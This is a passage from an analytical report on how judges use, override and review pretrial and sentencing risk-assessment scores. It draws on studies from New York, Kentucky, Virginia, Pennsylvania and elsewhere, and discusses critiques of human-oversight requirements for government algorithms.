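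The researchers first had to separate skill from leniency, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer failures. If a judge released 85% of people, they compared her results with what would have happened if the tool had released the 85% with the lowest scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers could not observe whether they would have failed on release. To estimate this, they again used random assignment, but in a different way. For each group of low scorers, they plotted every judge's release rate against the failure rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Many judges came close to releasing the whole group, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend far.

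Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, and they report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again. The result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent offenses, so it does not seem to come from judges caring more about some failures than others.

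A more startling claim, that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, and it depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have failed if released, compared with 15.9% of those who were free before trial. If both figures are right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have failed only about 9% of the time. But moving the 14.7% estimate by two of its own standard errors either way puts that 9% anywhere from zero to about 21%, so the judges may have detained riskier people than they released.

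The judges also had little information. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and rarely lasted as long as five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. The results therefore show how well judges correct a score from paperwork, but are a weaker guide to courts where a lawyer has time to produce evidence such as a hospital letter.

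The result also does not apply to every tool. This tool was built on local cases, whereas in the Dane County trial the PSA's recommendations led to more errors than the judges' own decisions, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A more advanced method would have made little difference in the mid-Atlantic city. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the points table with a model like the New York one, the failure rate fell by only another 0.4 percentage points.

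### What the better judges did differently

Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64), so the differences between judges were not just luck. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics the researchers tested, so it could easily be chance.

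Better and worse judges treated the facts in the score in nearly the same way but differed over facts outside it. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged with an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, or who were charged with violence against an adult. Those facts predicted failure, though the researchers do not report the figures behind this.

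In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the person could afford to pay, and less to race. Court records partly support these answers, since the better judges set cash bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often.

This suggests a second explanation for their results. If supervision or treatment helps people come to court and stay out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have fewer failures among the people she releases, even if she is no better at predicting who would have failed without it. The data do not show whether the results come from better prediction or better help. The difference may not matter to a court, but it affects what the other judges should learn.

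The findings about "high-skill" judges also call for caution because the researchers could not measure individual judges precisely. They put every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the tool was below 90% in this group, so a judge with an 85% chance of being worse would qualify. On average, the group did have a failure rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, but the facts that the researchers could code from the reports explain almost none of that advantage. Mental health and aggravating factors are plausible things for judges to consider, but nobody has shown that a judge who starts considering them will predict better.

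### Experiments with lay participants

Many controlled experiments on how people combine a score with other facts use members of the public, usually recruited online, who read short case descriptions and predict whether the person described will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that laypeople predicted about as accurately as COMPAS. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but algorithms predicted more accurately than people in three other datasets.

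The gap was larger when participants got no immediate feedback on their answers. Judges are in a similar position, since they may find out months later, or never, how someone behaved on release. Algorithms also outperformed people who had a longer list of risk factors. So giving people more information is not enough for them to match an algorithm, at least when the algorithm has the same information.

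Showing people a score seems to help them a little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. If participants had known exactly when to trust the algorithm, they would have been at least as accurate as it was.

A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen examined this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), again with lay participants. In the pre-trial part of the experiment, people who saw a risk score became more sensitive to increases in risk when they decided whom to detain. Their predictions could therefore improve while their decisions moved away from the balance they would otherwise have struck between safety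 and liberty. Seeing a score may draw attention to risk at the expense of other considerations, such as the job a defendant would lose in jail.

It is unclear how far this applies to judges. A judge decides such cases every week, knows the law and may have to defend the result, while a participant does it once for a small payment. On the other hand, participants see a tidy list of relevant facts, and a judge sees police reports, victims' statements and the accused. Experiments with lay participants can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is in court.

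### How sitting judges respond to scores

The eight judges in the think-aloud study came from two U.S. states and had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench. They completed an average of 4.4 cases each, adapted from real cases in Iowa. Most said they cared more about the charge and the risk factors than about the score, but several said they sometimes followed the recommendation, for example when it was close to their own view. One had been asked during training to go along with the PSA so that researchers could evaluate it, although its promoters say judges are free to depart from it.

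Some judges misunderstood the score or distrusted it. One objected that a young man with no record had a level of 2 for "new criminal activity" when he faced only one charge, apparently thinking the phrase referred to the current case. The level predicts a future arrest, and the man's age alone would explain it. Another judge thought the PSA useless in domestic violence cases. That could be a sound reason to rely on the facts of the case instead, whereas misreading the label is not.

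The researchers then tested whether an explanation would help. After each decision, they showed the judge a counterfactual explanation, a list of small changes to the person's record that would have changed the recommendation. For instance, one fewer missed court date might have led to a less restrictive form of release. The explanation was meant to help judges see how sensitive the recommendation was and decide how far to trust it.

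At first the judges took the changes for real events. One thought that a man with two missed court dates now had only one. Others could not understand how the same person could have some changes that made the recommendation stricter and others that made it more lenient. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges mostly ignored the changes because their job was to decide about the person in front of them. The second group of four judges had a live presentation beforehand and could mostly explain the idea correctly, but they reacted in much the same way.

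Eight judges are too few to show how common this confusion would be, but its consistency is a serious warning. A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail someone for a crime that never happened. The judges' indifference afterwards is easier to defend, because most of the listed changes had nothing to do with any dispute in the case. One judge saw a use for the explanations when a lawyer had given a reason to discount an old missed court date. The report could then show what the recommendation would be without that date. This is the same calculation as rescoring the man with the hospital letter, and it addresses an issue raised in court.

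A recommendation can also influence a judge without changing her view of the risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. A judge may expect more blame for a release that goes wrong if she acted against the recommendation than if she can point to it in her defense.

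*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* sets out a theoretical model of this, in which the judge treats the recommendation as a default and incurs a loss for overruling it. That loss could change the decision about the man with a 43% risk, even if the judge's estimate of his risk stays the same. Suppose her cut-off is 50%, so she counts a new arrest and an unnecessary detention as a loss of 1 each, and overruling a recommendation adds 0.2. If the recommendation is to detain, the expected loss is 0.43 + 0.2 = 0.63 from releasing him and 0.57 from detaining him, so she detains him. If the recommendation is to release, the expected loss is 0.43 from releasing him and 0.57 + 0.2 = 0.77 from detaining him, so she releases him.

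In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. People just above and just below that line have nearly the same record, so their risk should barely differ, yet the small difference in points had a large effect on whether they were released. The level that judges saw also changed there, from 5 to 6, so some of the drop may come from judges reading the higher level as a much higher risk.

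### Whether to see the score first

If a judge sees the score first, it may act as an anchor, an initial number that pulls later estimates towards it even when there is good reason to move away. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges were prone to anchoring, and studies of real sentencing decisions that point the same way. This research looked at numbers other than risk scores, so it shows that a risk score could anchor a judge but not how strongly.

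A related worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice when other information should override it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of it in the field studies they reviewed, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool faded over time. This does not contradict Albright's result, because a recommendation can change the outcome of a close case without stopping the judge from noticing a strong reason to depart from it.

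If the judge estimates the risk before seeing the score, the score can't anchor her estimate, but she could become attached to her own answer. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, lay participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Deciding first doesn't prevent double counting either. If the judge estimates a 40% risk from the file and then sees a score that implies 20%, both numbers rest largely on the same criminal record, so she should not multiply the odds as if the score were fresh evidence. A figure between the two would usually make more sense.

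Seeing the score first fits the odds rule better, because the judge starts from the recorded facts and adjusts only for what they leave out. The studies of sitting judges described here did not vary the order, so they cannot show whether this benefit outweighs the risk of anchoring. As a compromise, the judge could write down, before she sees the score, which facts lie outside it and how strongly each one points towards failure or compliance, and then adjust the score by those amounts. The score could not influence how she judged the threat or the hospital letter, and her notes would show whether she had counted the criminal record twice.

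## Overriding the recommendation

A judge who overrides a recommendation should be able to name a fact the tool leaves out, explain how it bears on the outcome the tool predicts, and put that reason on the record. Court records show that judges override recommendations often and, before trial, mostly in the harsher direction, but the records contain much less information about why.

### What a sound override looks like

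Suppose a county's table recommends cash bail for the 21-year-old shoplifting suspect from the earlier example. The judge might record: "I am not following the recommendation, because it rests partly on a missed court date. A discharge letter shows that he was in hospital that day, so the absence is weak evidence about whether he will come back. I am releasing him on his signature."

A harsher override needs the same elements. If the table recommends release without conditions for a defendant who threatened a witness the night before, the judge can name the threat, explain that it makes a new violent offence more likely, and order the defendant to stay away from the witness.

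Suppose the table recommends release and the judge writes: "Two prior convictions and a pending charge. Cash bail, $500." This counts the convictions and the pending charge twice, because the PSA already included them in its scoring. If a reason would apply to most people with the same score, the score probably already reflects it.

A fact missing from the score may have no bearing on the outcome the tool predicts. For example, the seriousness of a charge is a poor reason to override a tool that predicts only court attendance, unless people facing serious charges attend less often.

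Sometimes the judge accepts the estimate of risk but rejects the cut-off, perhaps because she thinks the county jails too many people who would have complied. She should say so, because she disagrees with the officials who wrote the table, and the same disagreement will come up in every similar case until they revise the table.

### New York City, 2021 to 2023

New York City's Release Assessment predicts only whether someone will attend court. Staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview the person before the first hearing, look up the criminal record and produce a score from 0 to 25. Unlike with the PSA, a higher score means the person is more likely to attend. The judge and both lawyers then receive one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (ROR), consider all options, or no ROR. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025)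 compares the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases.

| Most serious charge | Cases with an ROR recommendation | Judge granted ROR when the tool recommended it | Judge refused ROR when the tool recommended against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

These figures imply that judges were harsher than the recommendation in about 24,000 violent felony decisions and more lenient in fewer than 500. When the tool recommended ROR for someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of cases and chose supervised release, which is harsher than ROR but does not mean jail, in 29%.

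The tool predicts only court attendance, which may explain much of this gap. That prediction does not help a judge who fears that someone will hurt a witness. But New York law does not let judges set bail because they think a person is a danger to the public. Their decision must aim to bring the person back to court. However, the statute also lists other factors that judges must consider. Since 2022, these have included, in every case, past violations of protection orders, a history of using or possessing guns, and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm.

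The charge made a large difference even among people with the same score. Judges granted ROR to 95% of people with a perfect score of 25 who faced a misdemeanour charge, but to only 39% of those who faced a violent felony charge. A separate validation study found that 96% of released people with that score attended every court date. Worse attendance cannot justify the lower rate for violent felonies, because people released on those charges in New York attend more reliably than others. Judges also followed ROR recommendations in 48% of violent felony assault cases but only 11% of those involving firearms or other weapons, although felony weapons charges are also associated with better attendance. The judges were probably responding to the seriousness of the charge or to a fear of violence. Some may have been applying the factors listed in the statute, while others may have acted on a concern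 that the law does not let them consider.

The attendance figures cover only people who were free before trial, some of them possibly on bail or under supervision, so they do not show that everyone with a high score would have returned to court without conditions.

The tool's purpose can't explain the differences between boroughs, since they all use the same tool under the same state law. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed ROR recommendations 72% of the time in the Bronx and 58% in Brooklyn, but 39% to 43% in the other three boroughs. In Queens, the rate for these cases fell from 50% to 40% between 2021 and 2023. Prosecutors may be part of the reason, since each borough has its own district attorney and older research suggests that prosecutors' bail requests strongly influence judges.

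Goh and colleagues also found signs that judges double-counted facts already included in the score. Judges were less likely to follow an ROR recommendation if the person had a recent conviction, a pending case or several past warrants. They followed it about half as often for people with no current address as for people with long-settled housing. But the tool recommends ROR for every score from 19 to 25, and someone with several warrants will usually be near the bottom of that range. A judge who is more cautious about a 19 than a 25 is responding to a real difference that the recommendation does not show. Differences in score do not explain why judges refused ROR to 61% of people with a perfect score and a violent felony charge.

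The tool recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for 78% of Black, 78% of Hispanic and 77% of white people charged with violent felonies. When it did, judges granted ROR to 26% of the Black, 32% of the Hispanic and 43% of the white defendants. Controlling for criminal history, housing, charge, age, gender and borough reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. Goh and colleagues attribute the reduction to judges giving too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, but the other controls may account for some of it. The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias or details missing from the data, which put robbery and homicide in the same broad category.

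None of these figures shows whether a judge looked at the recommendation. A judge who releases most people charged with misdemeanours will usually agree with the tool even if she never reads its output, and a judge who sets bail in most gun cases may go against the tool without ever having considered following it. Researchers would need to watch hearings or question judges to tell deliberate overrides from coincidence.

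### Comparing judges who follow and judges who override

In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had overridden the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. The finding was part of a case in which the federal courts held that the county's cash-bail system was arbitrary and violated due process.

A high override rate does not show that the overrides were wrong. One way to find out is to compare judges who often follow recommendations with judges who seldom do. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed them at a high rate released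 over three times as many people as judges who followed them at a low rate, but the share of defendants who reoffended was no different.

This comparison is informative only if the judges had similar caseloads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Judge A hears 100 mostly low-risk cases and releases 75 people, while Judge B hears 100 mostly high-risk cases and releases 25. Nine of the people each judge releases have a new arrest. If Judge B matched Judge A's total by releasing another 50 people with the same risk as those she had already released, she could expect 18 more arrests. If a court had assigned the cases at random, Judge A's results would be a much better guide to what would happen if Judge B released more people.

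RAND found that the area a judge represents helps predict how often she follows recommendations. This finding makes this concern more pressing, because areas may differ in who the police arrest as well as in how judges think. Comparing judges in the same area would be more convincing than comparing judges across areas.

If the caseloads were similar, the result is strong evidence against many of the harsher overrides. Anwar and colleagues compared everyone assigned to each group of judges, including people who stayed in jail. Detained people have little chance to reoffend before trial, so judges who detain more people would normally have lower reoffending rates. Perhaps their rates were not lower because the additional people they detained were low risk, or because time in jail made later offending more likely. Either explanation would count against the extra detention.

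Judges who departed from recommendations often gave the charge and the criminal record more weight than the tool did. Judges' age and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed the tool, but the characteristics that the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. This fits the New York results, where much of the racial gap arose after the tool made its recommendation.

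### Kentucky: a gain that faded

Before June 2011, a Kentucky pretrial officer phoned the judge within a day of booking and could mention the person's risk level, but did not have to. A new law, House Bill 463, required them to discuss the risk level. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could still require money bail if she gave a reason, but according to Albright, two words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

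The legislature recommended release without money bail for scores below 14 on a scale that ran to 24. These low- and moderate-risk cases made up about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting such release in only 32% of all cases. If they had not changed their habits, they would have overridden the recommendation in at least 58% of cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

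At first, judges released defendants without money bail 50% more often in low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright attributes most of the increase to the recommendation, because judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. The rate rose by about 15 percentage points even for misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a tool.

Albright's data end in June 2013. A longer study by law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016, as The Intercept (2020) reported. A study that stopped after two years would therefore have overstated the lasting effect. Stevenson said that judges were returning to their old ways. Policy changes may also have contributed, because Kentucky changed its risk formula after June 2013, and Criminal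 Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that judges later received more leeway to ignore recommendations.

Judges also overrode the recommendations differently by race. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), summarizing earlier research, reports that Kentucky judges rejected lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, so racial disparities in release grew after the reform. Criminal Legal News quotes Stevenson as saying that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants but as a warning for Black defendants. If so, the label's vagueness contributed to the disparity.

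Pruss also reports that the tool did not increase the total number of releases, which is compatible with a rise in release without bail. For example, someone who would previously have paid $500 to go home now goes home without paying, which benefits that person but does not reduce the number of people in jail.

### Virginia: departures at sentencing

Virginia has used a risk tool since 2003 to identify people whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Virginia and Kentucky to show that a tool's effects depend on how judges use it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found in a fuller study published in 2024 that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer sentences than others with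 the same risk score.

Judges' departures for young people show why a sentencing override needs a different test from a bail override. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending gives them higher scores. But many judges consider a young person less to blame for the same crime. Pruss reports that Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and that judges prevented some of this by departing from its recommendations. Sentencing judges may consider blame, so a judge can reduce a 19-year-old's sentence on that ground without claiming that the tool got his risk wrong.

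Race is not a lawful reason for a longer sentence, so the departures that went against Black defendants are harder to defend. Differences in the facts of their crimes could explain some of the gap, but when judges follow a score selectively, people with equal scores may not be treated equally.

In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, following every recommendation to divert someone from prison would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. Because of the selective labels problem, they had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the true increase in reoffending could be larger.

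The tool's influence on sentences declined over time, as it did in Kentucky. A court that measures overrides only in the first year may therefore be misled about how judges will eventually use a tool.

### Pennsylvania: a tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and prior convictions to give a score from 0 to 18, but it does not recommend a sentence. If the person scores as low or high risk, the judge receives a recommendation to seek more information, usually a pre-sentence report by a probation officer, which might show whether an alternative to prison would be suitable.

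Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, describing it as "useless" and "a waste of time". Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment in general criticised it. Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they probably knew more about risk tools than most, which makes their indifference more significant. The commission's initial analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

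Pruss attributes this mainly to organisational problems, not to a general distrust of algorithms:

- Counties had different customs for ordering pre-sentence reports. Where judges already order them in nearly every case, or hardly ever, a prompt to order one is easy to ignore.
- The commission had removed controversial features after more than 100 mostly critical public submissions. An earlier version showed judges the score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows only "Additional Information" or "NA", so a judge who sees the prompt does not learn whether the person is at low or high risk.
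- Information about the tool did not reach judges effectively.

The commission's compromise avoided some harms, since a judge who never sees a high score cannot use it to justify a longer sentence. But it also removed most of what might have helped her. Probation departments might still have to write more reports without more staff, and defendants could spend longer in jail waiting for the reports. A 2019 audit by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had projected that counties would use reports more consistently, assuming that judges always followed the tool.

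The tool was still in place when Pruss published the study in 2023. Its history is a reason not to treat every departure from a recommendation as a considered override, because a judge who has never read the recommendation cannot have weighed it.

### Citing the score when it helps

Judges who do read a score may use it to defend a decision they would have made anyway. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those assigned to pre-trial hearings there. The judges cited scores selectively to justify harsher conditions, which helped them deal with heavy caseloads, public scrutiny, and the competing legal duties to protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions.

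A judge who cites risk scores selectively might justify detention by citing the score when it is high and the charge when the score is low. Each explanation could look reasonable on its own, and only someone who compared many of her cases would see the pattern. Esthappan's interviews show that some judges cite scores selectively, but not how often they do so or how many decisions would have been different without the score.

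Judges' own accounts suggest closer agreement with the tools than the New York records do. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pre-trial scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. The survey covered other courts, so the judges may have described their own decisions accurately. They may also have been thinking of routine cases, since New York judges followed 83% of ROR recommendations in misdemeanour cases. A court that wants to know its override rate should count decisions rather than ask judges.

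*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with judges who used the PSA in three jurisdictions. The judges looked at criminal background and past violence to assess how blameworthy someone was. Before trial, blame is not a lawful ground for detention, and the PSA has already counted most of that history. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that judges use the score to check a first impression. For that to work, a judge would have to consider the score whether it contradicts or supports her impression.

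### What might improve overrides

Gouldin (2024) argues in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making* that many pre-trial reforms may do too little to change how judges make decisions. Kentucky's law required judges to give a reason for each departure from the recommendation but accepted a stock phrase. The state's experience supports Gouldin's concern and suggests that requiring a token reason will not keep judges close to a recommendation for long. It doesn't show what a more demanding requirement would do, and because the recommendation and the duty to give reasons were introduced together, their effects can't be separated.

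A better form would ask the judge for the fact behind her override, the evidence for it and the outcome it affects. Software could warn her if the tool had already scored that fact. She could still override the recommendation, but she would have to explain what was unusual about the fact, such as an earlier conviction. In 2025, Virginia's legislature considered requiring written reasons but dropped the idea. None of the studies discussed here has tested such a form on judges.

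The form should also cover harsh decisions that follow a recommendation. If judges have to give reasons only when they depart from the tool, following it becomes the easiest option, even when a hospital letter supports a different decision. A judge who cites scores selectively could also detain someone because of a high score without explaining why she ignored the evidence in his favour.

Another proposal is to give judges feedback. Goh and colleagues recommend training and regular information about the tool's accuracy, emphasising the finding that a violent felony charge does not make someone less likely to attend court. DeMichele and colleagues propose regular exchanges between researchers and judges. The Hamilton Project (2019), a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, thought there was enough evidence to pilot giving judges information about their performance, but not yet to do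 so widely. It did think the evidence already justified a nationwide move away from detention and cash bail as the default for low-risk people. Kentucky's experience since 2011 suggests that such a default would need continued support.

Badly designed feedback could make judges harsher. Because of selective labels, a judge would learn only about her mistaken releases, and might conclude that she should detain more people. The court could reduce this problem by showing her how people with similar scores behaved after other judges released them.

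*Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* found no support for changing the presentation of risk assessment results to give them more influence on release recommendations. It also stressed the need to apply the results fairly to people of colour.

A senior judge could review a sample of overrides and look for reasons based on facts the score already counts. This would be better than limiting the number of overrides, because a limit would treat the hospital letter and the twice-counted conviction alike. People can also easily work around a limit, as Virginia's limit on pretrial officers' overrides shows. None of the studies of judges described here tested supervisory review.

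Publishing each judge's override rate would let lawyers and voters see differences like those in the RAND study, but it would be politically risky because many U.S. judges must win elections to keep their jobs. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames political pressure in the selection and retention of judges for blocking criminal justice reform. A published list of lenient overrides could add to that pressure, especially after a released person commits a serious crime. It would be fairer to report harsher and more lenient overrides separately, break them down by charge and race, and compare only judges who hear similar cases.

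## Reviewing before use or after the decision

A senior judge who reviews last month's overrides may find one that wrongly sent someone to jail, but by then the person may have spent a month there. A check before the hearing might have prevented this, but it would have taken time in every other case too, and most of those had no errors. Courts therefore have to decide which checks must come before anyone uses a score and which can wait until after the decision.

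### Four moments of review

People can review a score, or the tool that produced it, at four moments.

| Moment | Typical reviewer | Errors the review can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a court adopts the tool | Court officials, legislators, outside researchers | Weak predictions, unequal error rates between groups, a cut-off that nobody can justify | An officer's mistake in one case, accuracy that declines later |
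| Before anyone uses the score in a case | A second pretrial officer, the defence lawyer | Wrong identity, duplicate convictions, missing cases | Badly chosen weights, facts that no database holds |
| At the decision | The judge | Facts the tool leaves out, such as a hospital stay | Record errors that neither lawyer raises, poor accuracy overall |
| After the decision | An appeal court, a bail-review judge, auditors | Legal errors, new evidence, patterns across many cases | Whether a particular detained person would have complied |

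A bail review is a second hearing, at which a judge reconsiders the first decision about release. An audit examines many closed cases together.

Different kinds of review catch different errors, so one can rarely replace another. In Multnomah County, a second officer could have rechecked every violence flag without discovering that the flag barely predicts violence, because the arithmetic was correct. Lovins and Magnuson found the problem by comparing flags with arrests across thousands of cases. But that kind of audit could miss an officer counting one man's assault conviction twice, because the mistake would hardly change the averages, even though it could decide whether he is released.

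### Why check before the hearing

If a court jails someone by mistake, a later review can stop the loss from growing, but it cannot give back ten days in jail or a job lost in the meantime. A mistaken fine is easier to correct because the court can refund the money.

Mistaken detention is also hard to see afterwards. If police rearrest someone a judge has released, there is a police report and perhaps a newspaper story, but there is nothing to report when a judge detains someone who would have come back to court.

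Some errors that lead to detention leave evidence. Anyone who opens the court file, even months later, can discover that an officer counted a conviction twice. But if the officer scored a detained defendant correctly, no later check of the case can show that he would have complied with the terms of release, because courts observe only how released defendants behave (the selective labels problem). A court that waits for complaints will therefore learn about bad releases and clerical errors, but seldom about needless detentions based on accurate records.

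### How much delay a prior check is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court holds 1,000 hearings. In 50 of them, the score report contains an error that will lead to detention unless someone catches it. The judge catches 20% of the errors that reach her. A later review corrects the rest, but only after each person has spent 10 days in jail. The court is considering a check that would catch 60% of the errors before the hearing.

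| | Errors that reach the judge | Errors she misses | Days lost in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior check | 50 | 40 | 400 |
| Prior check | 20 | 16 | 160 |

The check saves 240 days in custody. But if it delays all 1,000 people's hearings, the wait also counts as time in custody. The saving averages 0.24 days per person, or a little under six hours, so a check that delays everyone by more than that adds more days in custody than it saves.

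The same result comes from a formula:

longest worthwhile delay = errors per hearing × share the judge misses × share the check catches × days until later review.

Here that is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.24 days. The last term is the wait for later review, so shortening that wait can achieve much of what a prior check does. If the court cut it from 10 days to 4, the 40 errors that the judge misses would add up to 160 days, the same as with the prior check, and nobody would wait longer for a first hearing.

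The court could also check only the reports that recommend cash bail or detention. If there are 200 of these and they include all 50 errors, only 200 people have to wait, and the check is worthwhile as long as the delay is no more than 1.2 days. But nobody would look for errors that make a person seem safer than he is.

The longest worthwhile delay depends a good deal on two assumptions in the example. The first is that the judge catches 20% of the errors that remain after the check. But the check may find exactly the obvious errors that she would have noticed herself. She would then catch none of the remaining 20, the loss would be 200 days, and the longest worthwhile delay would fall to 0.2 days. The second assumption is that later review finds every error. If it missed half the errors and those people stayed in jail for 60 days, the loss would be 1,400 days without the check and 560 with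 it, so a delay of up to 0.84 days would be worthwhile.

A check need not delay anyone, because a second officer could go through the pre-hearing checklist while people wait for their first court appearance. The main cost would then be the officer's pay. The argument that prior checks take too long is much stronger against those that postpone the hearing, such as waiting for an expert to examine the tool.

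### What only later review can find

Suppose a faulty database connection adds a nonexistent pending charge to one report in 50. An officer who checks 10 reports in a shift has an 82% chance of seeing none of these errors (0.98^10). If she sees one, she will probably correct it as an isolated mistake. An auditor who examines 1,000 reports can expect to find about 20, all with the same cause, and the county can then repair the connection.

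Reviewers who examine a tool before adoption have to guess how judges will use it, and reviewers in Pennsylvania guessed wrong. No test done before Kentucky's law took effect could have measured how much the law's influence would fade. A tool's accuracy can also change after adoption, for instance when a county starts sending text reminders and fewer people miss court.

Appeals can improve later cases as well as correct the one before the court. Eric Loomis lost his appeal, but because of it, every Wisconsin sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now include a list of warnings. But appeals are a poor way to find out whether a tool predicts well, because they depend on someone having a lawyer and a reason to challenge the score.

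All this makes later review necessary, but it does not justify postponing checks that a court can make earlier. A duplicate conviction is as easy to find before the hearing as after it, and a court can test a tool on old cases before using it on new ones.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws permit public bodies to use an algorithm as long as a person makes or reviews the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 bills, laws and other policy documents of this kind. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a pre-trial recommendation to release someone. His criticism therefore concerns the decision itself, the third of the four moments.

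Such rules appeal to governments because they seem to provide both the consistency of an algorithm and a person who can respond to unusual circumstances. Green argues that this compromise fails in two ways. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable, so agencies and vendors feel free to adopt them and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

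The justices in *Loomis* accepted a secret tool partly because judges remained free to disagree with its score, which shows how the second problem can arise in court. Research on public attitudes also gives the argument some support. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that a growing number of studies find people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, while evidence that the human reduces the risks remains limited. These studies measure comfort, not whether that comfort leads courts to adopt worse tools.

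Green proposes an alternative to both banning algorithms in government and letting them decide alone. An agency must first justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human in charge. The agency must publish the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

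The override rates in New York suggest that judges do not simply follow the tool, but a judge can override a tool often without catching its errors. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool. The field studies therefore cast doubt on the idea that judges defer too much, but they give little reason to rely on judges for quality control.

At a hearing, judges also listen to the accused, apply the law and answer for the result. These jobs would be worth keeping even if judges never improved a prediction, which is a good reason to require a human decision. But they don't justify accepting a weak tool, and Green objects to the inference that they do.

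A court can't show how its judges will use a tool until some of them have used it. It could first approve a trial with a fixed end date, in which judges see the score only in randomly chosen cases, and then decide whether to adopt the tool permanently. Dane County's experiment shows that such trials are possible.

Refusing a tool for lack of evidence has a downside too if, as Desmarais and colleagues argue, judges' unaided estimates are worse. The fair test is whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. Green's own standard is close to this, since he would require evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions.

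His second stage is less convincing. Alaska's release tables and Pennsylvania's sentencing tool both went through a public process, yet Alaska soon abandoned its tables and Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool. Public approval can legitimize a bad tool as easily as human oversight can.

### Which court tools the EU AI Act covers

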